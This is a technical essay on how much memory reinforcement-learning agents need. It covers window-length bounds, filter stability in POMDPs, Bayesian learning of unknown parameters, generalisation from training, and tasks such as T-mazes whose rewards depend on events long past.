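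For sources with many possible observations, Sharan and colleagues prove a sharper result from a different conjecture, about the hardness of random logic puzzles. If that conjecture is true, any method whose running time is polynomial in $d$ needs $d^{\Omega(\log n/\varepsilon)}$ observations, which is as many as simple counting needs, up to a constant factor in the exponent. Both results depend on unproven conjectures and apply to worst-case sources. The hard examples are very sensitive to noise, and Sharan and colleagues hope that prediction is easier for sources where a few corrupted observations do little harm.

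The window length the theorem requires can hardly be shortened. Adapting an example of theirs, suppose a source prints 90 random bits, repeats the first 10, and then starts again with new bits. A forecaster with a clock and a window of 89 can't see the original of any repeated bit when predicting it. It loses one bit on each of 10 steps in every 100, for an average error of 0.1 bit, whereas a window of 90 would reduce the error to zero. Past and future share 9 bits on average over the cycle, so the theorem's bound on the error for a window of 89 is $9/89$, or 0.101 bit.

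### What an average error leaves out

The hidden lamp seems to conflict with the theorem, because its hidden state is a single bit and yet no window is long enough to track it reliably. Suppose again that a press toggles the lamp with probability 0.1 at each step. The agent bets on the lamp at random moments, once in 1,000 steps on average, and then sees whether it was right. Past and future share at most 1 bit, so a window of 100 steps guarantees an average error of at most 0.01 bit per step. The actual average is about 0.0009 bit, because almost all steps have no bet and so add no error. But at nine bets out of ten, the window contains no earlier result and the agent has to guess. It wins about 55 percent of its bets, whereas an agent with one bit of memory would win them all.

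Sharan and colleagues conclude that their theorem is a kind of negative result where long-range structure matters, because it shows that average error is a poor measure there. Their example is *Sunspring*, a short film scripted by a neural network, in which most sentences make sense but no plot emerges. They suggest testing a forecaster only at selected steps, much as one tests a reader with questions about a story, or giving more weight to rare observations. They consider average error a reasonable measure for financial forecasting and for recognising printed characters. It is less reasonable for an agent that can ruin itself with one mistake.

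In addition, both forecasters being compared already know the source, so the theorem does not establish how soon a forecaster new to the source, with a short memory, will predict well.

### How an initial belief fades

An agent that acts can predict its next observation well and still choose badly, because its rewards may depend on hidden facts that its observations barely reflect. It needs a good belief state. Engineers call the rule that updates this belief a *filter*.

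An agent with a window of length $k$ is like one that started $k$ steps ago with some standard belief and has updated it correctly since. Its current belief is good enough if the starting belief no longer affects it much. *Filter stability* means that two agents who start with different beliefs, but then see the same actions and observations, come to agree.

The mail robot from the first section shows how this happens. Suppose one robot starts out 10 percent sure that there is mail and another starts out 90 percent sure. Both check the box and their sensors report mail, which raises their beliefs to 67 and 99 percent. One step later, both sensors report mail again, and the beliefs rise to 98 and almost 100 percent. Two observations have reduced the gap from 80 percentage points to about 2.

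An unexpected observation can also widen the gap. If the robots are 99 and 99.9 percent sure there is mail and the sensor then reports none, their confidence drops to 89 and 99 percent. Many theorems about filter stability therefore concern the expected gap, averaged over likely observations.

Kara and Yüksel (2021), in *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs*, describe two main ways stability can arise. The world's hidden state may change so randomly that where it started soon makes no difference, or the sensors may be informative enough to correct a wrong starting belief.

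In an earlier paper, Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, they used the first route to obtain an explicit rate. They measure forgetting by overlap. For each pair of current states, one adds up the probability that the two distributions over next states have in common, and the smallest total over all pairs is the *Dobrushin coefficient*. In their three-state example, the chances of moving to each state are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) from one state, (0, 1/2, 1/2) from another and (3/4, 0, 1/4) from the last. The overlaps are 2/3, 7/12 and 1/4, so the coefficient is 1/4. If $\delta_T$ is this coefficient for the state changes, taking the worst action, and $\delta_Q$ is the same quantity for the sensor, each step multiplies the expected gap between beliefs by at most

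$$(1 - \delta_T)(2 - \delta_Q)$$

In the example, this factor is below 1 only if $\delta_Q$ exceeds 2/3, so the sensor must give similar readings in every state. With a perfect sensor, the factor is 1.5 and the formula gives no guarantee, even though the agent needs no memory at all. A short memory can therefore be enough even when the factor is not below 1.

### When the sensors are informative

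Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, take the other route. They object to assumptions about how the world changes, partly because such assumptions have to hold for everything the agent might do. A designer usually cannot alter the world's dynamics but can often add sensors or buy better ones. Their condition, *observability*, is therefore about sensors only. For any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$, let $Ob$ and $Ob'$ be the distributions of observations that they predict. The condition is that, for some constant $c > 0$,

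$$\lVert Ob - Ob' \rVert_1 \ge c\, \lVert b - b' \rVert_1$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences. Beliefs that differ a great deal must predict noticeably different observations. A sensor that shows the true state half the time and a random state otherwise satisfies the condition with $c = 1/2$. The observations never have to reveal the state exactly, as they do in fully decodable problems.

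Under this condition, the expected gap between the full-history belief and a belief that started from a uniform guess $t$ steps ago is at most $S(1 - c^4)^t$, where $S$ is the number of hidden states. For 25 states and the sensor just described, the bound falls below 0.01 after 122 steps.

The exponential rate matters because an agent's errors accumulate over a plan. In a plan of $H$ steps, the error at each step must be about $\varepsilon/H$ to keep the total near $\varepsilon$. If errors shrink only in proportion to $1/k$, as in Sharan and colleagues' theorem, the window must be about $H/\varepsilon$ steps long, which is longer than the plan. If errors shrink exponentially, a window that grows with the logarithm of $H/\varepsilon$ is enough. Golowich and colleagues use such windows to find nearly optimal policies in quasipolynomial time. They also show that no method can do much better,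 assuming that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve.

Observability can hold even when some events are irreversible. A machine may break permanently, as long as every later observation gives some sign of it. The hidden lamp fails the condition because the agent sees the same things whether the lamp is on or off, so $c$ is zero. Kara and Yüksel mention a related standard result in control theory, that a controller without observability performs poorly at every memory length.

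The condition can hold only if there are at least as many possible observations as hidden states, so an agent with ten possible sensor readings can meet it only in a world with ten hidden states or fewer. The sensor must also distinguish between different beliefs about the state, not just between individual states. Suppose the hidden state consists of two bits and the sensor shows one of them, chosen at random. Any two states then produce different readings on average, but an agent that thinks the bits are equal and one that thinks they differ may expect exactly the same readings. Golowich and colleagues prove that planning can remain hard when the sensor only separates individual states.

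### A bound on lost reward

*Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2026) gives a formula for how much reward an agent loses by using a given window when it does not know the rules at first. The agent acts at random for a long time, counts what follows each pair of window and action, and then plans as if the windows were states. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, and a reward $n$ steps in the future counts $\gamma^n$ times as much as one now, where $\gamma$ is the *discount factor*.

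They make two assumptions. Whatever the agent does, every hidden state can follow every other in a single step, with probability at least $\alpha$. And every observation can occur in every state, with probability at least $\beta$. Together these imply filter stability. After each update, any belief gives every state a probability of at least $\alpha\beta$, so any two beliefs have a common part of size $\rho = S\alpha\beta$, and the gap between them shrinks by at least that fraction. With high probability, the total loss is then at most

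$$\frac{3\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4(1-\rho)^{k-1}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The first term covers errors in learning and planning, and more data reduces it. The second is the loss from using only a window of recent history. Jordan and Kamgarpour took this term from *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant, 2025), which showed that the loss falls exponentially with window length if the filter is stable. To see why the denominator is squared, suppose $\gamma = 0.9$. About ten steps' worth of reward then counts, and a wrong forecast at any of those steps may lead the agent to misjudge another ten steps' worth.

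With $\rho = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss from using a window of $k$ steps is at most $400 \times 0.95^{k-1}$, which first drops to 1 or less at $k = 118$. Total discounted reward can range from −10 to 10, so a loss of 1 is 5 percent of the range. For windows shorter than 60 steps, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds the whole range.

Learning with such a window may take an impractical amount of data. Ten hidden states with $\alpha = 0.05$ and a two-valued sensor with $\beta = 0.1$ would give $\rho = 0.05$. If the agent has four actions, there are about $10^{106}$ windows of 118 steps, and it has to estimate what follows each of them. The amount of data that Jordan and Kamgarpour prove sufficient is more than $10^{378}$ steps. By their formula, halving the permitted loss multiplies this amount by roughly $10^{44}$.

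Their simulation suggests that the bound is very cautious. The test problem has a hidden state with two values that switches with probability 0.05 at each step, and the agent can give up a turn to observe it reliably. Since $\rho$ is 0.0025, with $\gamma = 0.9$ the formula would require a window of 2,395 steps to limit the loss to 1. But after 44 steps, knowing the starting value shifts the probability of the current one by less than half a percentage point. Jordan and Kamgarpour tested windows of one to five steps. Longer windows allowed better policies, and with enough data the learned policies approached the best value in the simplified model for each length. They did not report how far those values fell short of what an agent using the full history could achieve.

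Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a similar bound from a weaker assumption in *Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs*. They require only that histories with the same last $k$ steps lead to beliefs within $(1-\rho)^k$ of each other. They cite work that verifies filter stability in software reliability, robot localisation and nerve-cell activity. These cases are some evidence that the condition holds in practice, but checking it requires a model of the system, which an agent in unfamiliar surroundings does not have.

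Cutting the history also distorts an agent's estimates of cost. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) therefore recommends that an agent with a limit on its costs leave a safety margin by planning with a somewhat lower limit.

### Why the bound excludes irreversible events

Suppose five of the ten hidden states in the example describe a working machine and the other five a broken one. Each state has at least a 5 percent chance of following any other, so a broken machine has at least a 25 percent chance of working again at the next step, whatever the agent does. The damage therefore lasts at most four steps on average, unlike spent fuel, deaths and leaked passwords, which don't reverse on their own.

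The assumption therefore excludes the cases in which an old event would matter most. Jordan and Kamgarpour recognise that their approach needs some such assumption. They write that a guarantee for finite windows seems hopeless without forgetting, since important information could lie arbitrarily far in the past. Anjarlekar and colleagues likewise explain that their stability condition keeps the system from becoming trapped in a subset of its states.

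Jordan and Kamgarpour note that a milder version would be enough, in which every state can follow every other after some fixed number of steps. Damage can then last longer but must still be reversible, and a larger number of steps generally means slower forgetting and a longer window. Permanent facts violate even the milder version. For example, a fixed rule that the agent has yet to learn acts as a hidden state that never changes.

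## Does being in an unfamiliar situation make the whole past relevant?

When an agent does not know the rule behind a process, the whole past can be relevant to its predictions, even if the process itself is memoryless. Suppose a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, and each toss is independent of the others. An agent that knows this can predict the next toss without remembering any earlier ones, because the chance of heads is always 0.7. For an agent that does not know the bias, each earlier toss is evidence about the bias, and therefore about the next toss.

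The central objection to the short-memory assumption is that an unfamiliar situation may make the whole past relevant. *Experimentation Platforms Meet Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states that an unknown parameter typically destroys the Markov property and turns an MDP into a POMDP, with the parameter as a hidden part of the state.

### A coin with an unknown bias

Suppose the agent starts out with a *uniform prior*, which means that it considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, Bayes' rule gives

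$$\Pr(\text{heads next}) = \frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

*On Individual Risk* (2014) uses the example of someone who has seen 75 heads and 25 tails and wants to know the chance of heads on toss 101. With a uniform prior, the answer is 76/102, or about 0.745.

The table shows how well this rule works when the true bias is 0.7. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between the agent's forecast and 0.7. In the last column, the agent bets at even odds on whichever side it considers more likely.

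| Tosses the agent uses | Typical error | Bets won |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.157 | 63.5% |
| 20 | 0.095 | 68.7% |
| 100 | 0.045 | 70.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 70.0% |

An agent that uses its full history moves down the table as it gains experience, but an agent that uses only the last five tosses stays in the top row even after a million tosses. About one time in six, those five tosses include at most two heads, so it bets on tails.

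How much forgetting hurts an agent's choices also depends on the decision. If the coin landed heads 95 percent of the time, the agent with a window of five would bet on the wrong side only about 0.1 percent of the time.

A longer window helps here, unlike in the hidden-lamp example. The error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the window's length, so a fixed window never removes it completely, but a long enough one can make it as small as the agent needs.

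### Why order does not matter but every toss does

An agent's probabilities are *exchangeable* if rearranging a sequence does not change the probability that the agent gives it. The learner's probabilities for the coin have this property. It gives heads, heads, tails a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, and tails, heads, heads a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2. Both products are 1/12, although the learner's forecasts for the individual tosses differ.

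The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that exchangeability always has this kind of explanation. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) states the theorem for sequences of 0s and 1s. If an agent regards an endless sequence as exchangeable, its probabilities are the same as if the sequence came from a coin with a fixed but unknown bias $\theta$:

$$\Pr(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \int \theta^{S_n} (1-\theta)^{n-S_n}\, dF(\theta)$$

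Here $S_n$ is the number of 1s so far, and $F$ describes the agent's initial beliefs about the bias. The formula contains the total number of 1s but not their positions, so the agent can keep two totals instead of a list of every outcome. *Exchangeable Processes* proves a converse, that a process is exchangeable if its statistics don't change over time and forecasts depend only on how often each outcome has occurred.

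Every toss still affects the learner's forecast, since changing any one toss from tails to heads, whether the first or the latest, raises the forecast by $1/(n+2)$, or about 0.01 after 100 tosses. For any window length $k$, two records of the same length can agree on their last $k$ tosses but contain different numbers of heads before that, so the learner's forecasts differ. So although the tosses are independent once the bias is known, they are not a Markov process of any finite order to a learner who doesn't know it.

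*Quantum and Classical Bayesian Agents* (2021) explains why learning requires exchangeability and not independence. An agent that regards the tosses as independent, with probabilities it has already settled on, has no reason to change its forecast however many heads it sees. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) adds that for de Finetti, exchangeability expressed what the agent knows, not a physical property of the coin. The agent may have reason to reject exchangeability. If the coin becomes more biased as it wears, as *On Individual Risk* supposes in one example, the order of the tosses matters and recent ones deserve more weight.

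### How much the past reveals about the future

In *Predictability, complexity and learning*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby measured how much a learner can gain from a longer record. They used a standard physical model of a row of magnets to generate three strings of 0s and 1s, each a billion symbols long.

In one string, each symbol had a fixed 88 percent chance of matching the one before it. Anyone who knows this can predict the next symbol as well from the last one as from a longer record.

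In another string, they reset the strength at random every 400,000 symbols, and it could be negative, in which case neighbours tended to differ. Between resets, each symbol still depended only on the one before it. But an agent that sees a single 1 and doesn't know the current strength can't tell whether to expect another 1 or a 0, because matching and alternating are equally likely beforehand. It has to look at a longer stretch, and its estimate of the strength keeps improving as the stretch grows. The remaining string also had random resets, but distant symbols influenced each other too, so there were many strengths to learn.

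Bialek and colleagues calculated the *predictive information*, which is the mutual information between the last $N$ symbols and the future. For the string with the fixed strength, it stayed constant as $N$ grew. For the string with a single unknown strength, it grew with the logarithm of $N$, and for the string with many unknown strengths it grew faster, as a power of $N$. More generally, if the rules contain $K$ unknown numbers, then for large $N$

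$$I_{\text{pred}}(N) \approx \frac{K}{2} \log_2 N$$

plus a constant. Each doubling of the record adds half a bit for each unknown number, without limit. The bound of Sharan and colleagues, $I/k$, therefore gives no guarantee for such a learner, because $I$ is infinite.

The useful part of the record is nevertheless small. With a uniform prior, 100 tosses of the coin contain about 75 bits on average, but only about 2.7 of those bits help predict future tosses. For 1,000 tosses, the figures are about 726 bits and 4.4. Bialek and colleagues describe this as a law of diminishing returns, since a shrinking fraction of what an agent observes helps it predict. An agent could therefore discard nearly all the information and predict just as well, but not by keeping only the latest observations. The last five tosses provide only 0.9 bit about the future, because the evidence is spread evenly over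 the whole record.

### Choosing actions while learning the rules

An agent that acts can seek out evidence as well as wait for it. Suppose an agent has a few pulls to divide between two slot machines. One gives 1 point with a known probability of 0.6, and the other gives 1 point with an unknown probability, over which the agent has a uniform prior. With three pulls or fewer, the agent should play only the known machine. With four, it should try the unknown machine first and keep playing it as long as it wins, for an expected total of 2.43 points instead of 2.40. This gain depends on remembering the result. An agent that tried the unknown machine once and then forgot the result would expect only 2.30 points.

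With four pulls, the agent needs to remember only which machine it used last and whether it won. With five, it needs to remember more, because the right response to a loss depends on the results before it. If the agent wins once on the unknown machine and then loses, it should go back to the known machine, but if it wins two or three times and then loses, it should stay with the unknown one.

The *Bayes-adaptive MDP*, which Duff introduced in 2002, describes such problems in general. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains the version for an agent that can see the state but doesn't know where its actions lead. The agent keeps a count $\phi_{s,a,s'}$ of how often action $a$ in state $s$ has led to state $s'$, with starting values that express its prior. It then predicts

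$$\Pr(s' \mid s, a, \phi) = \frac{\phi_{s,a,s'}}{\sum_{s''} \phi_{s,a,s''}}$$

and adds one to the matching count when it sees the result. If the state includes these counts as well as the agent's physical situation, the process is Markov again. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) achieve the same by adding the full history to the state. Either way, the repair works only because the new state contains the relevant information from the entire past.

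The best policy then satisfies the Bellman equation for the enlarged state:

$$V^*(s,\phi) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a,\phi)\, V^*(s',\phi') \Big]$$

The updated counts $\phi'$ appear on the right-hand side, so the value of an action includes the value of what the agent learns from it. An agent that solves this equation explores exactly as much as is worthwhile, given its prior. It still can't expect to do better than an agent that knows the rules, and it usually does worse because it must use some actions to learn them.

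Solving the equation is rarely possible. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* shows that a problem with $|S|$ physical states can have $|S|^t$ enlarged states after $t$ steps, which is almost 10 million for five physical states and ten steps. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the exact solution as computationally intractable. An agent that has to learn the rules loses the computational advantage of planning by state.

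Ortega and Tishby (2016), in *Memory shapes time perception and intertemporal choices*, simulated how much memory different players of two slot machines need. A player that knew one machine paid 25 percent of the time and the other 75 percent always chose the better one and needed no memory. Players that had to learn the odds needed to remember how many times they had won and lost on each machine across all their earlier pulls, but not the order.

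How quickly the past became informative depended on what the players already knew. One player knew that each machine paid either 25 or 75 percent of the time, which left four possible combinations. The information its past provided about its future levelled off at about 2 bits, just enough to identify one of the four. For a player that considered every possible pair of odds, the information grew logarithmically, and the fitted curve reaches about 4.5 bits after 200 pulls and continues to rise. Both results are for players that chose machines at random.

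### When training leaves the rules uncertain

Many AI agents learn in one set of situations and then act in others. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) that such an agent faces a POMDP in each new situation, even if it can see the whole state. They call this the *epistemic POMDP* because the partial observability comes from the agent's limited knowledge. Several MDPs are usually consistent with the agent's training experience. In the epistemic POMDP, one of these is drawn at random at the start of each attempt, with probabilities that match the agent's beliefs after training. The agent sees its state but not which MDP it is in. If the agent's prior is correct, the best policy for this POMDP is also the best one for the new situation.

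In their example, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters. It can follow a hand-drawn map, which clearly shows the right enclosure to anyone who can read it, or it can look through the windows of all the enclosures, which works in 95 percent of zoos. The robot can learn to read every map perfectly in the zoos where it trains, so standard training leads it to rely on maps. But if it misreads more than 5 percent of the maps in new zoos, looking through the windows is the better strategy. The task is fully observable because the map shows where the otters are, and the uncertainty comes from the robot's limited training.

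Ghosh and colleagues then tested a related problem with real data. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses its label from ten options. If it guesses wrong, it loses 1 point and must try again with the same picture, up to a limit of 20 guesses. They trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard method that treats the task as an MDP. On new pictures, the agent either succeeded at once or repeated the same wrong answer until it ran out of guesses. Two variants performed equally well in training but better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other tried the labels from most to least likely, ruling out each wrong one.

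Suppose an agent has unlimited guesses and its first guess is right 80 percent of the time. If the nine remaining labels are equally likely when it is wrong, the size of the difference is easy to calculate.

- An agent that repeats its first guess never succeeds on 20 percent of the pictures. (With the 20-guess limit, it would average 4 mistakes per picture.)
- An agent that guesses at random from all ten labels after a mistake has one chance in ten each time. It makes 10 mistakes on average when its first guess is wrong, or 2 per picture overall.
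- An agent that eliminates labels makes 5 mistakes on average when its first guess is wrong, or 1 per picture overall.

This is good evidence against acting on the current observation alone, but not against short memories in general. The agent that guesses at random needs to remember only that it has failed. Even elimination requires very little memory, because an agent that sees the picture and its last guess can rank the labels again and try the next one. An agent needs a longer record for the slot machine and the coin because each result is only weak evidence, whereas a wrong guess about the picture rules out a label for certain.

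Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a policy can be best in almost every world the agent considers possible and still be a bad choice. In an example adapted from their proof, pressing a button earns 1 point in 99 percent of those worlds and loses 200 points in the rest. Pressing it at every step has an expected value of −1.01 points per step, which is worse than pressing it at random half the time. Without memory, the best policy is never to press, which earns nothing. An agent with memory can press once and continue only if it gains a point, for an expected total of about 97 points over 100 steps, though it still has a 1 percent chance of losing 200 points.

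### A new situation has little history yet

A defender of short memories can reply that a window of length $k$ contains the entire history for the first $k$ observations, so a newcomer forgets nothing during that time. In the game with four pulls, the latest result was enough for optimal play. Much of the benefit of experience may also come early. With the 70-percent coin, increasing the number of tosses from 5 to 20 raises the share of bets won by 5.2 percentage points, and the next 80 tosses add only 1.3.

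The work of Bialek and colleagues makes this reply more precise. After $N$ observations, a learner's expected error, compared with an agent that knows the rules, is about

$$\frac{K}{2N \ln 2}$$

bits per step when $N$ is large. For the coin, this is about 0.007 bit at $N = 100$, which few decisions would be sensitive enough to notice. An agent with a window of 100 tosses pays that price at every step, while an agent with a full history pays less and less, but for many purposes both errors are negligible.

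However, the necessary window grows in proportion to the number of unknowns. Suppose a robot moves between 25 squares in four directions and doesn't know where any move leads. There are 100 combinations of square and direction, each with 24 unknown probabilities, so $K$ is 2,400. By the same formula, the robot would need a window of about 240,000 steps to reduce its error to 0.007 bit. A window of 100 steps contains, on average, one trial of each combination.

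If the number of unknowns has no limit, the benefit of a longer record fades more slowly. Ortega and Tishby simulated a player that believed it was moving through an endless series of slot machines with different odds. The information its past provided about its future grew roughly as the length of the record to the power 0.63, so each doubling of the record added about 55 percent. Bialek and colleagues mention hints that language may also belong to this class.

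The reply is therefore right about short encounters and about situations with few unknowns. But in a long encounter with complicated rules, an agent that keeps only a short window of recent experience never becomes familiar with the situation unless it stores what it learns elsewhere.

### Habits store earlier experience

Most agents do store experience that is no longer in the window somewhere else. A trained policy reflects such experience, as in the pole-balancing program from the first section, and an agent rarely enters a new situation with a uniform prior. De Finetti's later work on *partial exchangeability* describes how old experience should carry over. As *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016) explains, if an agent regards two coins as similar but not identical, tosses of one should have some influence on its forecasts for the other.

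How well this works depends on whether the new situation resembles the old ones. Suppose earlier coins have left an agent with beliefs equivalent to having seen 70 heads in 100 tosses. For a new coin, it combines these beliefs with the last five tosses and gives heads a probability of $(h+70)/105$, where $h$ is the number of heads in those five. If the new coin also has a bias of 0.7, the typical error is 0.01, smaller than a beginner's error after 1,000 tosses. If the new coin has a bias of 0.3, the agent's average forecast is 0.68 and doesn't improve with more tosses. An agent with the same initial beliefs and a full history would reach an average forecast of 0.50 after 100 tosses and 0.34 after 1,000.

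A strong habit thus makes a short window harmless in familiar conditions but more harmful in unfamiliar ones, because correcting the habit takes a lot of evidence and the window limits how much the agent can use. An agent could instead revise its habits over time, but its distant past would then still affect its choices through those habits, so it would no longer depend only on recent experience.

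Training can also teach agents the wrong habits. In *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020) studied agents that practise on a limited number of fixed game levels. On a fixed level, the same actions always have the same results, so an agent that recognises the level can predict what comes next. For instance, if only one training level has two enemies before the first platform, an agent that has met them could know the rest of the level. Bertran and colleagues prove that the whole history therefore becomes relevant during training, even if the underlying game depends only on its current state. The effect fades as the number of levels grows.

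They compare the resulting policy to a speed-runner, a player who has memorised a level and finishes it as fast as possible. Such a policy earns the most reward in training but may do badly on a new level, where a cautious player who relies on the general rules of the game would do better. More memory can make the problem worse, since it gives the agent more clues for identifying the level. In a new situation, the history that helps is evidence about that situation, and an agent that has learned to use its memory to recognise old levels may not use that evidence well.

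Ghosh and colleagues found that stored habits can fail badly in new situations. They used PPO, another standard method, to train an agent to solve computer-generated mazes. With only 50 training mazes, the agent's performance on new mazes fell as training went on, until it did worse than the random policy it had started with.

### Randomising instead of remembering

An agent without memory can avoid repeating a mistake for ever by choosing at random. In the guessing game, suppose it chooses label $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$ every time. If $y$ is the correct label, it makes $1/\pi(y) - 1$ mistakes on average. With $p(y)$ for the probability that $y$ is correct, the expected number of mistakes is

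$$\sum_y \frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)} - 1$$

Ghosh and colleagues show that the best choice is to make $\pi(y)$ proportional to the square root of $p(y)$. In the ten-label case, the agent should choose the label it considers most likely 40 percent of the time and each of the others about 7 percent of the time. It then makes an average of 4 mistakes per picture, which is far better than never finding the answer. An agent that remembers that it has failed makes half as many mistakes, and one that works by elimination makes a quarter as many.

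An agent without memory has to randomize in the right place. In another of their examples, an agent goes down a branching path, turning left or right at each of $n$ levels. The goal is either at the far left or at the far right, with equal probability, and after each failure the agent returns to the top. The best policy without memory is to choose a side at random at the top and then keep turning the same way, which takes two attempts on average. With ten levels, an agent that turns at random at every level needs an average of 1,024 attempts. One that chooses its side at random but then turns away from that side a tenth of the time needs about five, and with 30 levels it needs about 42. An agent with memory tries one side and then the other, which takes 1.5 attempts on average.

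Ghosh and colleagues built a practical method, LEEP, on this idea. It trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each for departing from a combined policy. The combined policy leaves open any action that at least one of the four favours, so it tends to be more random where they disagree. LEEP was compared with PPO on four video games, after training on 200 levels of each. On new levels, LEEP scored clearly higher in three games and about the same in the fourth. In the test with 50 mazes, it avoided PPO's decline.

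LEEP's policies choose actions from the current state alone, so these results show that a memoryless agent can do better in new situations if it accounts for its own uncertainty. They do not show how much it would gain from memory, because the experiments compared LEEP with other training methods, not with agents that remembered more.

Randomising helps only an agent that can try again after a failure. It doesn't help an agent that has to forecast the next toss of a coin and remembers only the last five, because a random forecast contains no information about the tosses the agent has forgotten.

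## What goes wrong when the world depends on events long past?

An agent that knows every rule of its world may still need old experience, because an event long past can matter without leaving a visible trace. The hidden lamp is one example, and others arise in navigation, medicine, written language and dealings with agents who remember. A defender of the Markov assumption can always add the missing fact to the state, so the dispute is about how much harder the larger state makes the agent's task.

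### The T-maze

Psychologists have long used T-shaped mazes to test memory in rats, and AI researchers use simulated versions. In one common design, the agent starts at one end of a long corridor, where a sign points left or right. The corridor splits at the other end, with food on the side the sign indicated. The junction looks the same whichever way the sign pointed.

Suppose the corridor takes 1,000 steps and the food is worth 1 point. An agent that remembers the sign earns 1 point every time. An agent with a window of 100 steps has forgotten the sign long before it reaches the junction. It knows that it should follow the sign, but not which way the sign pointed, so it guesses and earns 0.5 points on average.

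Forgetting hardly worsens the agent's predictions. At almost every step the next view is more corridor, which both agents predict perfectly. The forgetful agent is missing only one bit, which side the food is on, and one bit over 1,000 steps is an average error of 0.001 bit per step. That is well within the limit that Sharan and colleagues' theorem sets on average error, yet the agent loses half its reward.

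The agent would also have trouble noticing that its window is too short. To an agent that has forgotten the sign, the food's position looks like a fair coin toss, and some mazes really do place food at random. Lengthening the window from 100 steps to 200, 500 or 900 would not reveal the difference, because the result would be the same.

An agent can solve the maze with a window of just over 1,000 steps. If the corridor is bare and the agent always walks forward, this is manageable, since only about 2,000 different windows occur, one for each combination of sign and position. But if a light in the corridor is on or off at random at each step, there are $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$, possible windows, and the agent will practically never see the same one twice. It would do better to remember one bit, the direction of the sign, provided it knows that this bit is worth keeping.

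### How badly can an agent do without memory?

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, show that an agent's reward can fall sharply when its observations become less complete. Their example has two states that look identical and two actions, A and B. Action A always takes the agent to the first state, and B always to the second. The agent gains $R$ points whenever it changes state and loses $R$ points whenever it stays, so it should choose B in the first state and A in the second.

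An agent that sees only the current observation can't tell the states apart. If it follows a fixed rule, it chooses the same action every time, so it changes state at most once and then stays there forever. The table shows the total discounted reward for $R = 1$ and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$.

| How the agent chooses | Total reward |
|---|---|
| It sees the state and always changes it | 10 |
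| It alternates between A and B, starting with the wrong one | 8 |
| It picks A or B at random with equal odds | 0 |
| It always picks the same action, and the first one is right | −8 |

The gap between the best and worst rows is

$$\frac{2\gamma R}{1-\gamma}$$

or 18 points here. Singh and colleagues point out that it can be made as large as one likes by increasing $R$. That is true of almost any loss, since a larger $R$ simply makes every point count for more. The loss as a share of the possible range is more informative. Totals in this problem lie between −10 and 10, so the agent loses 90 percent of the range. In general the share equals $\gamma$, and it approaches 100 percent as the agent gives more weight to the future.

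Even a very short memory fixes most of the problem. Because A always leads to the first state and B to the second, an agent that remembers its last action knows which state it is in and can take the other action. A window of two observations includes the action between them, so it is enough for a perfect score after the first step. The T-maze is a stronger objection to short windows, because a designer can make the corridor longer than any given window.

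Worst cases may also be unusual. According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, memoryless policies perform fairly well in many partially observable tasks, particularly when the agent learns them with methods that optimize total reward directly.

Singh and colleagues also give reasons to accept some loss. Methods that estimate the hidden state usually assume that the designer knows how many states there are, and they can need a lot of data. Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, call such methods "notoriously expensive" and study random memoryless policies as an alternative.

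### Rewards that depend on earlier events

The past can matter even when the agent sees everything around it. Suppose a robot earns a point for bringing coffee to someone who has asked for it, and nothing otherwise. The person, the desk and the mug look the same in both cases. The robot may be able to predict every image its camera will record and still not know which deliveries will earn a point.

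Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove proposed a treatment of such rewards in 1996. The designer states the condition for a reward in a logic that can refer to the past, such as "the robot delivers coffee now, and someone has asked for it since the last delivery". A program then works out which facts about the past the robot has to track, and adds them to the state. Here one fact per desk is enough. Let $u_t$ be 1 if a request is outstanding after step $t$ and 0 if not. Then

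$$u_{t+1} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if a new request arrives} \\ 0 & \text{if the robot delivers coffee and no new request arrives} \\ u_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Once the state includes $u_t$, the reward again depends only on the current state and action, however long ago the request was made, so the robot can plan with dynamic programming.

Each fact about the past that an agent must remember can double the number of states. A robot that serves 20 desks and moves on a grid of 25 squares has $25 \times 2^{20}$ states, or about 26 million, which a computer can still handle. If a delivery counts only within ten steps of the request, the robot must also track how old each request is, and the number rises to $25 \times 11^{20}$, or about $1.7 \times 10^{22}$.

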